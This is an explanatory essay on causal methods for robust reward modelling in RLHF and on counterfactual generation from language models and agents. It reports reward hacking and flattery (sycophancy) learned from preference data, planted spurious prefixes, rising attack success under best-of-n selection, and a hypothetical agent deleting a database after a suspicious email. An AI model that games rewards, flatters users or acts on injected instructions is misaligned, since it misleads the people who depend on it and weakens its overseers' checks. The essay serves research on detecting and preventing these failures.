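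## Can causal factors stop a reward model from rewarding the wrong things?

Causal-LLaVA and similar methods change the network that produces the answers. Unwanted correlations can also enter through the training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

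### How length and flattery earn reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

p(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, and the probability depends only on their difference. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training raises the probability of the annotators' choices. If they usually chose the longer answer, for whatever reason, the model can lower its training loss by scoring longer answers higher.

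The next stage magnifies such errors because it trains the language model to produce whatever scores highly. A penalty for moving too far from the original model limits this but doesn't prevent it. The score can then rise while the answers stay the same quality or get worse, which is called reward hacking.

Flattery seems to be a real case of rewarding the wrong thing. Sharma and colleagues found in existing preference data that annotators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. But *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that the evidence linking RLHF to more flattery is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes.

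Researchers describe the problem with a causal graph, in which arrows run from the prompt and answer to two groups of factors. Suppose a customer writes, "Can I clean my kettle with bleach? I think it's fine." Causal factors include whether the answer is correct, and spurious ones include its length and whether it agrees with the customer. In an ordinary reward model, both groups have an arrow to the score. Researchers aim to remove the arrow from the spurious group to the score.

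If annotators like agreement, then agreement is a cause of their choices. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by drawing an arrow from the spurious attribute directly to the annotator's label. Agreement can therefore cause the label and still be spurious, in the sense that developers don't want it to affect the reward. Developers can't determine from a record of people's choices which causes should affect the reward.

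### Penalising a named attribute

Wang and colleagues require the developer to name the spurious attribute. Their goal is counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, defined for predictors in general. Let T(z) be the prompt and answer as they would have been if the attribute had the value z. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant if

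r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

Ordinary data contain only one version of each answer, so nobody can check this equation directly. Wang and colleagues instead sort the answers into bins, by length for example, and penalise differences in reward distribution between the bins. They acknowledge that independence between reward and attribute is necessary for invariance but not sufficient.

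To test the penalty, they used prompts that included the user's tentative answer to a question, and put the phrase "Yes, you are right" at the start of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. They then trained Llama-3 8B with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per test prompt. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the penalty, and 19.8% with a variant that applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers.

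Veitch and colleagues' theory helps explain why the variant did better. A perfect reward model gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one. Since the phrase mostly accompanies correct answers, the average reward is 0.8 with the phrase and 0.2 without it. The plain penalty therefore penalizes this model even though it ignores the phrase. Among correct answers alone, the average is 1 with or without the phrase, so the variant does not penalize the model.

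In general, the right penalty depends on the causal structure behind the correlation, and the wrong one can discard useful information. Choosing between them is not easy in practice. On film reviews whose sentiment correlated with concepts such as music, the variant reduced bias the most but lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the plain penalty raised average accuracy to 88%.

The developer also has to know which attributes to name. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that even state-of-the-art reward models have several biases, including flattery and overconfidence. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can shift training pressure to others, and correcting for length is most likely to interact with flattery and expressed confidence.

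### Training on edited answers

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, start from a list of good qualities instead. In their method, Crome, a second language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy and relevance. It then helps to create two kinds of extra training pair:

- **Causal pairs** differ in one quality. The language model makes a good answer worse in that respect, or a poor one better, while trying to leave the rest alone. The better version gets the "preferred" label.
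- **Neutral pairs** place two answers under an unrelated question, with a label that says they are tied.

For example, the language model might remove the safety warning from an answer about descaling a kettle. The original answer should win, but it is also longer, so this pair alone could teach the reward model to give points for length. Under the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?", both answers are useless, and the tie teaches that the extra length is worth nothing. The loss for a tie is

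−½ [log σ(r₁ − r₂) + log σ(r₂ − r₁)]

which is lowest when the scores are equal.

A reward model could satisfy every tie in the neutral pairs and still learn to reward length, as long as it did so only when an answer is on topic. The theory behind Crome doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that edits are perfect and that spurious attributes don't depend on causal ones. Removing the safety warning violates the second assumption because it also shortens the answer.

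The experimental results are nevertheless encouraging. The table shows the percentage of pairs that reward models built on Gemma-2-9B ranked correctly. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and reWordBench alters RewardBench's examples in ways that should not change their meaning.

| Method | Data like the training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
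|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| RRM | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Crome | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

Crome did slightly worse than the ordinary model on familiar data and much better on unfamiliar data, as expected if the ordinary model relied on cues specific to its training set. Some of the gain depends on which language model makes the edits. When Gemma-3-27B replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's scores fell to 85.2 on RewardBench and 67.9 on reWordBench.

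Crome also didn't stop answers from becoming less safe when the reward model had more of them to choose from, though it slowed the decline. In one test, Gemma-2-9B wrote several answers to each harmful prompt and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. With two answers to choose from, attacks succeeded 32.2% of the time with Crome and 32.8% with the ordinary reward model. With 32 answers, the figures rose to 39.4% and 42.1%.

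### CausalRM

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to do without a list of either good or bad attributes. Their method, CausalRM, processes each prompt and answer as follows:

1. A language model computes h, the final-layer activation at the last token.
2. An encoder turns h into two vectors, a "causal" part z_c with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part z_n with 512. For each number, it outputs a mean and a variance, and training draws a value from the corresponding normal distribution.
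3. A linear reward head computes the score from z_c alone.
4. A linear decoder reconstructs h from both parts.
5. Another linear head, the adversary, predicts the annotator's choice from z_n.

The full loss is the Bradley-Terry loss for the reward head plus four weighted terms:

L = L_pref + 0.001 K_c + 0.001 K_n + 0.001 L_rec − 0.05 L_adv

K_c measures how far the distributions for z_c are from a standard normal distribution. It limits how much information z_c can carry about h, because z_c would carry none if it had that distribution for every h. K_n does the same for z_n. L_rec is the squared error in reconstructing h, and it encourages z_c and z_n together to preserve h. L_adv is the adversary's Bradley-Terry loss.

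Training updates the adversary to lower L_adv and the encoder to raise it. A gradient reversal layer between them allows both updates in a single step. It passes z_n to the adversary unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −1 during backpropagation, so the encoder's update makes z_n less useful for predicting the annotator's choice.

For the mathematics tests, Yang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table shows how often each reward model ranked a pair correctly, then how often the language model trained with it got the right final answer. "New" problems come from datasets not used in training. Before RLHF, the language model scored 66.9% on familiar problems and 80.0% on new ones.

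| Reward model | Pairs, familiar | Pairs, new | Answers after RLHF, familiar | Answers after RLHF, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 67.8 | 83.1 |
| GoalRM | 68.3 | 82.2 | 72.5 | 88.5 |
| InfoRM | 66.1 | 82.5 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 74.0 | 89.6 |

CausalRM has the best average in every column, but after RLHF it leads GoalRM by only 1.5 points on familiar problems and 1.1 on new ones. The scores for pairs also predict the final result poorly. GoalRM ranked new pairs slightly less accurately than the ordinary reward model, but it produced a much better language model.

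Accuracy collapsed when the language model was trained with InfoRM, which compresses h into a single vector with no separate non-causal part. The model often left out the box in which the scoring program looks for the final answer, so the drop is partly due to formatting rather than worse mathematics. It still counts as reward hacking, because InfoRM's predicted reward diverged sharply from the true accuracy.

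Another experiment may explain the missing boxes. Yang and colleagues changed the boxed answer from right to wrong in 700 pairs and left the rest of the solution alone. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, the ordinary model's in 65.0% and InfoRM's in only 29.1%. If a reward model's score barely changes with the boxed answer, the language model has little incentive to fill in the box. Because the experiment intervenes directly on the answer, it is also the best evidence that CausalRM's score depends on correctness.

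However, the comparison with InfoRM doesn't isolate the effect of splitting h. InfoRM used a weight of 0.1 for its version of K_c, a hundred times CausalRM's weight, and CausalRM's own accuracy fell when Yang and colleagues raised its weight to 0.01. Their ablation "without factorization" has exactly the same scores as InfoRM, so it probably has the same problem. Some of the four-point gain on familiar pairs that they credit to the split may come from the lighter penalty.

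Dialogue has no answer key, so Yang and colleagues used another language model, Qwen3-Max, as the judge. On prompts like those in training, it preferred the model trained with CausalRM in 54.8% of comparisons and the model trained with the ordinary reward model in 12.1%. The rest were ties. Two other judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-k2.5, also favoured CausalRM over every baseline. But language models may also favour long or flattering replies, so the judges' agreement is weaker evidence than careful human ratings would be.

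### What keeps a spurious cue out of the causal part?

Yang and colleagues also planted a cue in dialogue data. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training, then to 30% of both in testing. The ordinary reward model's accuracy was 59.2%, 11.4 points lower than when it was trained on clean data. CausalRM's was 70.6%, a drop of only 1.7 points. Wang and colleagues' penalty reached 67.1%, even though it used information about the cue.

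This strong result is hard to explain from the loss. If the prefix was added independently to the two answers in each training pair, it appears only on the preferred answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and only on the rejected one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When just one answer has the prefix, it is the preferred one 94% of the time. The scores that best predict the labels therefore include a bonus for the prefix of log(0.64/0.04), or about 2.8 points.

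No term in the loss specifically penalises encoding the prefix in z_c. L_pref rewards including it because it predicts the label. The adversary removes anything that predicts the label from z_n, so z_c is the only place left for it. K_c penalises all information equally, and its weight is tiny. Recording the prefix clearly in one coordinate would add about 0.01 to the loss but could lower L_pref by as much as 0.3.

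So a model that fully minimised this loss would treat the prefix as causal, and something else in training must have limited the prefix's influence. Removing K_c lowered the result on familiar data only slightly, from 70.6% to 70.1%, while removing the adversary lowered it to 67.3% and removing K_n lowered it to 63.9%.

The reversed gradient also changes the language model that computes h, which may weaken the cues that are easiest to read. A fixed prefix is among the easiest. The short training, a single pass through the data, may also have contributed. Neither effect would separate causes, and neither would necessarily protect against subtler cues. Training probes to read the prefix from z_c and z_n would show which of them, if either, still encodes it.

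Yang and colleagues prove that the learned causal part matches the true one as a block. The proof assumes several environments that differ only in their spurious factors, and a learned representation whose distribution is the same in all of them. The second condition would exclude the prefix from z_c if the prefix were common in one dataset and rare in another. But CausalRM trains on a single dataset without environment labels, and its loss never compares environments, so the theorem assumes the invariance that training was supposed to produce. Yang and colleagues suggest using several environments, or explicit measures of the spurious attributes, in future work.

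### Information that the labels lack

Edited answers can supply some of the missing information. Suppose developers add pairs of answers that differ only in the prefix, and label them as ties. If there are as many of these as there are original pairs in which only one answer has the prefix, the best fixed bonus drops from 2.8 points to about 0.9, ignoring differences in content. It doesn't reach zero because answers with the prefix still win more often in the original labels. Crome's ties come from unrelated questions, so they help only if the reward model generalises from them to relevant ones.

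The ties work because they add a judgement about what should not matter. Crome gets its judgements from a language model, which can make mistakes. If the language model listed "warmth" as a quality of good answers, Crome's edits might teach the reward model to reward flattery.

Disagreement between annotators is another source of information. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factors all annotators care about can be recovered as a block if each annotator's score is linear in the factors and the annotators are varied enough. If one annotator likes long answers, another likes bullet points and both like correct answers, only correctness is shared. But if everyone likes flattery, flattery will look like a causal factor. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that annotators are likely to share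 biases because they often work under the same conditions. Checking whether they agree would not expose such a bias.

Ng and colleagues' experiments cover only the easier case, in which the developer names the spurious attribute. On a test with planted agreement, their method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for Wang and colleagues' penalty and 47% for an ordinary reward model. Random scoring got 49%, so even the best method was not very reliable.

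The prompt can also provide a training signal. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer, and uses the error to adjust the reward model's training. On Gemma-2-9B, this raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 86.8%. The decoder scored original answers above stylistic rewrites 87.7% of the time, but did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it seems to measure relevance more than quality. Lu and colleagues switch the adjustment off for some pairs because a safe refusal can look off-topic.

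Their theory assumes that spurious attributes are independent of the prompt. This may be reasonable for wordiness but not for flattery, which depends on what the user believes. The planted phrases have a similar limitation, since a reward model could learn to ignore "Yes, you are right" and still favour answers that agree with the user in different words.

A better test of flattery would be to edit the prompt and keep the answers fixed. In the bleach example, one could change "I think it's fine" to "I think it's dangerous" and compare the scores of two answers, one calling bleach safe and the other calling it unsafe. The gap between the scores should be the same after the edit, because the customer's opinion doesn't affect whether bleach is safe.

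## Can these representations tell us what would have happened otherwise?

A trained reward model normally gives the same score to the same text, so comparing its scores before and after an edit shows exactly how the edit changed the score. Questions about chatbots and customers are harder because a chatbot picks its words partly at random, and a customer's mood depends on things that nobody recorded. To work out what would have happened in a particular case, we have to keep those random choices and unrecorded factors the same while changing the thing we are asking about.

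### Infer, change, recompute

Take the kettle reviews again, with invented numbers. Let defect be 1 for a broken kettle and 0 for a working one, and let

anger := 2 × defect + u₂

length := 40 + 30 × anger + u₃

where length is in words and both noise terms average zero. A customer with a broken kettle has an anger score of 3 and writes 150 words. Finding out how long the review would have been if the kettle had worked takes three steps:

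1. **Infer the noise from what happened.** A typical customer with a broken kettle has an anger score of 2, so u₂ = 1. A typical review at anger 3 has 130 words, so u₃ = 20.
2. **Change the variable.** Set defect to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
3. **Recompute with the same noise.** Anger becomes 0 + 1 = 1, and length becomes 40 + 30 + 20 = 90.

Causality researchers call these steps abduction, action and prediction. Without abduction, we would get the average review of a working kettle, which is 40 words long. This customer is more irritable and wordier than most, so would have written 90.

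### Where experiments run out

The calculation relied on knowing the equations, and we can't always learn them from experiments. Let U be a fair coin and X a setting the experimenter controls. Compare two mechanisms, Y = U and Y = X xor U, where xor gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match.

| Coin | Y = U, with X = 0 | Y = U, with X = 1 | Y = X xor U, with X = 0 | Y = X xor U, with X = 1 |
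|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both mechanisms give Y = 1 half the time, whether X is 0 or 1, so we cannot distinguish them by setting X and counting the outcomes. If we observe X = 0 and Y = 0, then U must have been 0 under either mechanism. If X had been 1, the first mechanism would still have given Y = 0, but the second would have given Y = 1.

The same problem can arise with a single refusal. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the maximum dose of a painkiller, and it refuses. Would it have answered if the user had claimed to be a nurse? A developer reruns the prompt a thousand times with the claim and a thousand times without it, and the chatbot refuses half the time in both cases. This could happen if the claim made no difference to any run, or if it reversed the outcome of every run.

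We can infer more from an experiment when the refusal rates differ. If the claim cut refusals from 50% to 10%, then at least 80% of the original refusals would have become answers, because at most 10 of every 50 could have remained refusals. Even when the rates are equal, an extra assumption can determine what would have happened. If the claim never turns an answer into a refusal, equal rates mean that it never turns a refusal into an answer either.

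This limit applies to latent factors too. A method could recover every factor and every causal link, and predict the effect of every intervention, without determining what would have happened in a particular case. Many of the methods described earlier assume that each factor is a linear function of its causes plus noise. That assumption makes it possible to calculate counterfactuals, as in the kettle example, but data like those in the coin example cannot confirm that the assumption is true.

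### Replaying a language model's luck

In a language model, the only unknown noise comes from the sampler, which picks each token at random. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, and Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, independently wrote this choice as a structural equation:

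next token := the token w with the largest ℓ(w) + u(w)

Here ℓ(w) is the network's score for token w, called a logit, and each u(w) is an independent draw from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This rule picks each token with exactly the probability the model gives it.

Sampling can be pictured as a race in which each token draws a random distance from an exponential distribution and runs it at a speed proportional to its probability. A token with twice the speed of another is twice as likely to beat it as to lose to it. Taking minus the logarithm of the finishing times gives the formula above, up to a constant. An edit to the prompt changes the speeds but keeps the distances, so the original winner can lose only if some rival's speed is multiplied by a larger factor than its own.

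Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token so they can replay the noise exactly. Reusing the original seed would not work if the edited input had a different number of tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues start from existing text whose noise was not saved. At each position, they draw a value for the winning token's total, draw lower totals for all the other tokens, and subtract the logits to get the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the procedure can give different counterfactual texts.

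### Why the choice of noise matters

Other samplers produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. Inverse transform sampling lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks whichever token lies under a random point. Suppose a reply can begin with three words, in this order:

| First word | Probability before an edit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
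| "Sorry" | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "No" | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Before the edit, "Sorry" covers the stretch from 0.4 to 0.6. After the edit, "No" covers that stretch, so a reply that began with "Sorry" would have begun with "No", even though the edit made "Sorry" more likely. If "Sorry" came first in the list, it would cover 0 to 0.2 before the edit and 0 to 0.3 after, so the reply would still begin with "Sorry". The answer depends on the arbitrary order of the vocabulary. In the race, "Sorry" wins again in any order, because no rival speeds up by a larger factor.

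Ravfogel and colleagues give another argument for Gumbel noise. If a sampler adds independent noise from the same distribution to each logit and picks the token with the largest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities when there are more than two tokens. But a sampler doesn't have to work this way, and other noise models also avoid the problem with "Sorry".

Replaying Gumbel noise also always raises the probability of the token originally observed, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out. If an edit turned a character from a man into a woman, the replay would still give "he" extra probability wherever the original used it. Or suppose the model refused a request, and an edit then cuts its chance of refusal from 60% to 30%. If refusing and answering are treated as two tokens, the replayed model has a 50% chance of refusing again. Other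 noise models with the same refusal rates allow any value from 0 to 50%. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates alternative versions of student writing, uses recovered noise to control how closely the new text follows the original. This shows that the similarity between the replay and the original is partly a design choice.

For a deployed chatbot, the right noise model is whichever one its software uses. If the developer has saved the noise, they can determine exactly what the same software would have written after an edit. But if the software uses inverse transform sampling, part of that answer may reflect only the order of tokens in the vocabulary.

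### What edits and steering change

Ravfogel and colleagues used their method to look for side effects of altering GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B. The alterations included editing a fact, steering towards truthfulness, steering from male to female, and instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). The original models continued 500 openings from Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The researchers then inferred the noise behind these continuations and generated what each altered model would have written with the same noise.

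Most of these sentences had nothing to do with the alterations, so an ideal intervention would have left them nearly unchanged. The fact edits came closest. Edits that moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, or koalas from Australia to New Zealand, typically changed 10–15% of the text, as measured by edit distance. The other interventions changed more, and gender steering altered unrelated sentences. In one case, Llama 3 had wrongly described an academic as a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and the instruction-tuned version wrongly described him as a politician instead.

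Edit distance probably overstates some of these effects. The method assigns noise to positions in the text, so if the altered model adds one token early on, it samples every later token with different noise than the original model used for that token. The rest of the sentence can then diverge even if the alteration has little further effect.

The researchers also examined 75 sentences that originally placed the Louvre in Paris. After the edit, 54.6% placed it in Rome and 45.4% still said Paris. Many of the new sentences also changed other details. In one, the founding date changed from 1308 to 1108 and the founder from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects or to spurious associations in the model. But a museum in Rome would plausibly have had a different founder, so some of these changes may be proper consequences of the edit. Telling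 these consequences apart from the other changes requires a causal model of museums, which the noise does not provide.

Chatzi and colleagues edited the text instead of the model. Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses her crew and family. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same sampling noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but the new story ended with Maeve reunited with her lost love. Since the noise was identical, the new name must have shifted the model's probabilities enough to change the plot. Across 4,000 edited replies, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original than sampling with new noise did. Inverse transform sampling preserved less of the original than sampling with Gumbel noise did.

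They also had Llama 3 generate census records for 114 people with incomes. The median income was the same for men and women, but when they switched a person's sex and replayed the noise, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The average effect is interventional, so sampling many new records after each switch could also reveal it. Replaying the noise makes the comparison less variable and shows which individual records change.

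### Learned world models for agents

These methods show what a model would have written. A developer whose agent acts in a kitchen or edits a database also needs to know what the agent's actions would do. In *Language Agents Meet Causality*, Gkountouras, Lindemann and colleagues (2024) attached a learned causal world model to Llama 3 8B for this purpose.

Their system uses BISCUIT, a causal representation learning method that recovers factors from sequences of images and actions. It relies on each factor having its own pattern of when the actions affect it. One network turns an image into separate factors, and another predicts how they change after an action described in words, such as "you toggled the cyan traffic light". A small set of labelled images links the factors to named variables, and fixed rules turn the variables' values into a sentence. To plan, Llama 3 proposes actions, the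 world model predicts the results, and Llama 3 judges which results look promising.

The researchers tested the system in a simulated kitchen and in a small grid of cars and traffic lights. In the baseline, Llama 3 predicted the results itself from a description of the environment and two relevant examples.

| Test | With the causal world model | Llama 3 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: predict the result of 1 action | 82% | 48% |
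| Kitchen: predict the result of 4 actions | 63% | 11% |
| Grid: predict the result of 1 action | 95% | 39% |
| Grid: predict the result of 8 actions | 76% | 0.5% |
| Kitchen: reach a goal at most 4 actions away | 44% | 11% |
| Grid: reach a goal at most 8 actions away | 42% | 6% |

The gains are large, but they may have little to do with causality. The grid's world model was trained on a million images of that environment, whereas Llama 3 was given two examples. (With 1.5% of the images, the R² between learned and true factors fell from 0.99 to 0.60.) An ordinary world model trained on the same data would be a fairer baseline. Llama 3 8B is also far weaker than current models. The tests involve predicting what an action will do, so they never require inferring the noise behind a past event.

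*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) provides the missing comparison, but in simulated systems of 10 or 20 variables with no language model. Its planner simulates each possible action for three steps, rejects those with unsafe predicted results, and does nothing if no actions remain. The table shows the planner's excess safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner that knows the true system and 1 matches one that assumes actions change nothing.

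| Test | Causal model, observed variables | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, familiar type of action | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10 variables, setting two variables at once (never seen in training) | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 20 variables, familiar type of action | 0.41 | 0.53 |

The first difference is within the noise. We would expect the larger gain on new combinations of actions if the mechanisms are independent, because a model that has learned each one separately can recombine them.

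These results are for a causal model that received the true variables. When the same model had to learn latent factors, its score in the first test worsened to 0.68, behind all three ordinary models. Its training did not ensure that each latent coordinate matched the observed variable with the same number, so an action could change the wrong variable. When the planner instead set the observed variable directly, the score improved to 0.34, about level with ordinary models given the same help. Madapathi also trained the models to carry out the three counterfactual steps, using pairs of outcomes that shared the same noise. This training helped the causal model only in the larger systems and didn't help the other models.

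### Vision-language models and moving shadows

*CausalVLBench* (Komanduri, Bhaila and Wu, 2025) tests whether vision-language models can answer counterfactual questions without a separate world model. One of its three systems has a light, a pendulum and the pendulum's shadow. The model receives an image, the causal graph and the current values in words, and must say what all four values would have been if one of them had been changed. The table shows average accuracy when the model is given no worked examples.

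| Variable changed | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum angle | 65% | 70% |
| Light position | 65% | 73% |
| Shadow length | 100% | 100% |
| Shadow position | 99% | 93% |

Changing the shadow affects nothing else, so a model can succeed by updating one value and copying the other three. Changing the pendulum also changes the shadow, so only the light position can safely be copied. If the models got the angle and the light right, the scores in the first row imply they got only about 30% and 39% of the shadow values right. Komanduri and colleagues warn that copying inflates the overall averages, which were above 80% for both models.

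The pendulum task doesn't test the hardest step, inferring the noise, because the angle and the light fully determine the shadow. A better test is a system in which a ball raises the water level in a leaking glass. To predict what a smaller ball would have done, a model has to infer how much water the glass held. Both models scored lowest on this system when the ball's size changed (62% for Qwen and 68% for Gemini). But the ball also affects more variables than the hole or the water level does, so the low scores may not be due to the inference.

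These models are well behind current ones, so their scores don't show what the best models can do now. The difficulty had not disappeared by September 2026, when *CCRV-Bench* (Gao, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 14 multimodal models on causal questions about single images of physical scenes. When the researchers added constraints designed to expose shortcuts, average performance fell more on predicting the outcome of an intervention than on the other three kinds of question.

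### Which counterfactuals safety checks need

People use the word "counterfactual" for three things that call for different evidence.

| Kind | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| About the model | Would the chatbot have answered if the user had claimed to be a nurse? | Rerun it with the claim added and the same noise |
| About the world | Would the patient have avoided an overdose if the chatbot had answered? | Combine facts about the patient with a causal model of what the patient would have done |
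| Fluent text | The chatbot writes, "Yes, I would have answered a nurse." | Compare the text with an answer obtained in one of the other two ways |

Fluent text is the easiest evidence to obtain and the weakest. Zečević and colleagues suggested in 2023 that language models may be "causal parrots", which repeat causal statements from their training data without reasoning causally. A stronger model may reason well about medicine and still be wrong about itself. Chatzi and colleagues note that ordinary language models do not record the sampler's state. In the painkiller example, even if a chatbot had its exact refusal rates, it could not determine from them which refusals the claim would have reversed.

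Many safety checks don't need counterfactuals. A developer can test whether a model behaves worse when it believes nobody is watching by running it many times with and without that belief and comparing how often it misbehaves. An agent that checks an action before taking it also needs only to predict the effects of an intervention, but that intervention is in the world rather than in the model.

Investigating an incident does require a counterfactual about the model. If an agent deleted a database after reading a suspicious email, investigators will want to know whether it would have done so without the email. The choice of noise model hardly matters if the probabilities are extreme. For example, if the agent deletes the database 99% of the time with the email and 1% of the time without it, then about 99% of the deletions that follow the email would not have happened without it. For less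 extreme probabilities, the developer would need to have saved the sampler's state, which takes only a few numbers per token. Replaying the agent cannot show whether the deletion harmed anyone, because that depends on the world outside the model.

Investigators need latent factors when they ask about a concept inside the model, such as whether the agent would have stopped if it had recognised the email as a trick. As with the earlier question about recognising harm, replaying the noise then helps only if they know which activations to change.
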